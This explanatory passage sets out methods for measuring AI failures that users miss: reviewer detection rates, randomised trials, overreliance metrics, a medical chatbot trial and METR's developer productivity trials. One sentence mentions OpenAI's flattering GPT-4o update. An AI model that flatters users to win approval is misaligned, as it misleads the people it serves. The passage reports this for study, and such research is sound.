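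The tax authority had reached similar totals with a different method, which relied partly on examiners rechecking returns with extra information. For the 1982 tax year, Feinstein estimated that filers owed but did not pay $47.0 billion, and the tax authority estimated $46.2 billion. That agreement is encouraging. Less encouragingly, the model implied that examiners caught a smaller share of false deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. Calculated from hidden income alone, the multiplier for 1985 was 3.03.

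Feinstein explains that the absolute failure rate is hard to establish because the records show only the product of the failure rate and the detection rate. A single inspector's count of defects has the same limitation. Comparing inspectors shows who detects more, but the estimate of the overall level may still depend on the mathematical form the researcher chose for the probabilities of failure and detection.

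For AI failures, a company could create the necessary differences by assigning answers to reviewers at random. Suppose reviewer A finds errors in 6% of answers and reviewer B in 3%. Because assignment is random, both receive about the same share of wrong answers, so if neither raises false alarms, B's detection rate is about half of A's. The true error rate could still be 6% if A catches every error, or 12% if A catches half.

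Comparison with a reference reviewer would show what share of errors A and B each detect. Feinstein suggests giving a set of cases to examiners known to be outstanding and using their results to calibrate everyone else's. If an expert who looked up every claim found errors in 9% of a random set of answers, A's detection rate would be about 67% and B's 33%. Similarly, the company could randomly prompt some users to check an answer and compare the errors they report with those reported by users who saw no prompt. Comparing two versions of the chatbot would not work as well, because a new version may change both the number of errors and how easy they are to see.

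Feinstein's model assumes examiners never report evasion where there is none, but chatbot users do object to correct answers, so a company would have to verify their reports or add false alarms to the model. The company would also need separate detection rates for plain and confident errors, and a reference reviewer who can recognise both.

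## Measuring decisions and outcomes instead of complaints

Unlike audits and overlap estimates, a randomised trial doesn't need someone who can recognise an error in the AI's output. Researchers randomly assign people to get an AI system or go without one, then score each person's final decision or outcome against ground truth. Because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI.

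Suppose a housing charity gives 1,000 randomly chosen tenants a chatbot and leaves another 1,000 to find advice as usual. A year later, official records show that 90 tenants with the chatbot missed a legal deadline, compared with 60 without it. The chatbot caused about 30 extra missed deadlines, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 53. Because the count comes from official records, the estimate would be the same even if all 90 tenants were happy with the chatbot and blamed themselves. Researchers also don't have to find the wrong answers in the transcripts or work out which tenants would have met the deadline without the chatbot.

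Comparing groups is not enough if the outcome is approval, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

### How much bad advice people accept

A trial's average doesn't show whether people followed good advice or bad. To find out, researchers usually have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, and 20 used this design.

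The next table shows 1,000 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions. People get 600 right on their own, and the AI's advice is right in 850 cases.

| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 310 | 210 | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **780** | **220** |

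Three measures summarise these decisions:

- *Overreliance* is the share of wrong advice that people accept: (30 + 90) / 150 = 80%.
- *Underreliance* is the share of right advice that people reject: 100 / 850, or about 12%.
- *The net change in accuracy* is the final score minus the unaided one: 78% − 60% = 18 percentage points.

The AI in this example is clearly useful, yet 120 of its 150 failures went unnoticed. If everyone who rejected its advice complained, the company would receive 130 complaints, 100 of them about correct advice.

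The 80% includes 90 cases in which the person had already made the same mistake and the AI only confirmed it. Some researchers leave these out because they are not clear evidence that the person relied on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two stricter measures, which cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. People kept their right answer against wrong advice in 30 of 60 cases (50%), and they switched to right advice in 210 of 310 (68%). These measures are better for judging how the AI changed people's decisions, but the broader one is better for counting unnoticed failures, since advice that confirms a mistake is still wrong and may stop the person from looking further.

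*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies report only whether people with AI do better than people alone. That figure can improve even when the AI changes more right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a new version gives right advice in 900 of the 1,000 cases, and users trust it enough to accept everything. Accuracy rises from 78% to 90%, and objections fall to zero. But if users' first answers were right in 40 of the 100 cases where the advice is wrong, the AI now spoils 40 decisions instead of 30.

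*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar split in an experiment. Adding written explanations to AI advice improved people's overall handling of it by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

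Reporting overreliance alone would be just as misleading. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some remedies reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, including "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. A warning strong enough to make everyone keep their first answer would prevent the 30 spoiled decisions in the table, but it would also prevent the 210 corrected ones, and accuracy would return to 60%.

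### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial of ordinary chatbot users. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

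Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers could therefore score every answer without asking participants what they thought of the advice.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies a success rate of somewhat under half.

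In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users were therefore only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

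In some of these cases, the chatbot gave the right answer but the user did not use it. A trial counts these cases even though the chatbot's output was not wrong. This is useful for learning how patients fare, but a developer still needs the transcripts to find out what went wrong.

People who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had chosen the right level of care no more often and had identified relevant conditions less often. A satisfaction survey would have counted in the chatbot's favour. People who had used the other two models showed no such difference in opinion.

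The trial used written scenarios, so participants were not actually ill or frightened, and it tested models from 2024. The level of care patients seek matters more to their safety than the name of their condition, and the chatbots did not detectably improve or worsen participants' choices of care. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would. Cheaper tests did not predict the trial's results. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

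### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether an AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

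| Source of estimate | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time, so even its lower end is inconsistent with the developers' impression. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, having forecast 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

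The measured times came mostly from the developers' own logs, and the researchers used screen recordings as a check. The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how their times with AI compared to their times without it. Someone who finishes a task in two hours with AI never learns how long it would have taken without AI, just as a user who accepts a wrong answer never sees the right one. Noticing the AI's errors did not correct the developers' impression. They rejected more than half of its suggestions and still believed that it had saved them a fifth of their time.

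The trial is evidence about self-report, not about how today's tools affect speed. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew unusually well. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that if effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase.

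Other, weaker evidence also suggests that self-reports are more favorable than objective measures. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. Those results come from different studies of different tasks, so perception may not explain the whole gap. The wording of questions probably contributes, because someone who disagrees that "my productivity improved" may mean that it stayed the same or that it fell.

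METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median self-reported speed-up of 3x. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. But METR knew of only one study that had surveyed and timed the same people, its own trial of 16 developers, so the size of the usual overestimate is unknown.

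### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) called these figures an unreliable signal and said the true speed-up was probably larger.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each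 task had taken.

Randomisation makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on six of ten tasks and by 60% on the other four, and all ten take equally long without AI. Across all ten, AI saves 27% of the time. If developers keep the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, perfect randomisation will still give a saving of 5%.

A newer design gives everyone an AI, which avoids the unpopular condition of working without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. The outcome was the program's running time, which doesn't depend on anyone's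 opinion. But the pilot covered a single task, and comparing two models cannot reveal harm that both cause.

### Slow trials, short tasks and rare harm

Trials take so long that their results often describe models people have stopped using. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published 16 months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double more than four times in 16 months. Trials may also become more expensive, because the control group's work takes ever longer compared with the same work done with AI.

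Detecting rare harm requires very large trials. If one person in 1,000 suffers a certain harm without AI and two in 1,000 suffer it with AI, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bean's trial had 600 responses per group. For failures this rare, an audit that concentrates on risky conversations is usually more practical.

Most trials also stop when the participant finishes the task, so they can miss harm that appears later or elsewhere. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased how much code engineers produced, but the companies' final output did not rise to match. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the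 engineers would have recorded the gain and missed the extra work for reviewers. The companies were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so other changes could explain part of the pattern.

Slow harm is even harder to measure. If students learn less because they rely on a chatbot, only a later exam without it would reveal the loss. Diffuse harm can reach both groups. If AI-written errors spread across the web, people in the control group will read them too, so comparing the groups will show no difference.

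### Whether benefits should offset failures

A developer could object that counting failures gives an unfair picture of a useful system. In the table of 1,000 decisions, the AI's advice corrected 210 mistakes and turned 30 right answers into wrong ones, so people made 180 fewer mistakes with it than without it.

The objection is right when the question is whether people should have the AI at all. More than half of the chatbot users in Bean's trial chose the wrong level of care, but the control group did no better. Without that comparison, mistakes that people make anyway would have been counted against the chatbots.

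The net figure is much less useful for deciding what to fix. An AI that corrected 180 mistakes and turned no right answers into wrong ones would produce the same gain of 18 points, so the two systems would look identical in a comparison of group averages. If people score 60% without AI and 78% with it, the AI may have turned no right answers into wrong ones, or as many as 220 in 1,000, because everyone who ended up wrong with it might have been right without it. Researchers can count the gains and losses separately by having people answer before and after seeing the advice. But in ordinary use few people settle on an answer before asking the AI, and doing so may make them more likely to defend it, as may have happened with the doctors in the dermatology study.

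A simple net count also treats every decision as equally important. With severity weights, the AI in the table would do more harm than good if each spoiled decision did more than seven times as much harm as a corrected one prevented (210 / 30 = 7).

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A tenant who loses the right to contest a rent increase because of a chatbot is not compensated when the same chatbot helps a neighbour write a better letter. Drug trials address this problem by reporting side effects separately from the average benefit, so a doctor can prescribe a drug that helps most patients and still know which patients to monitor.
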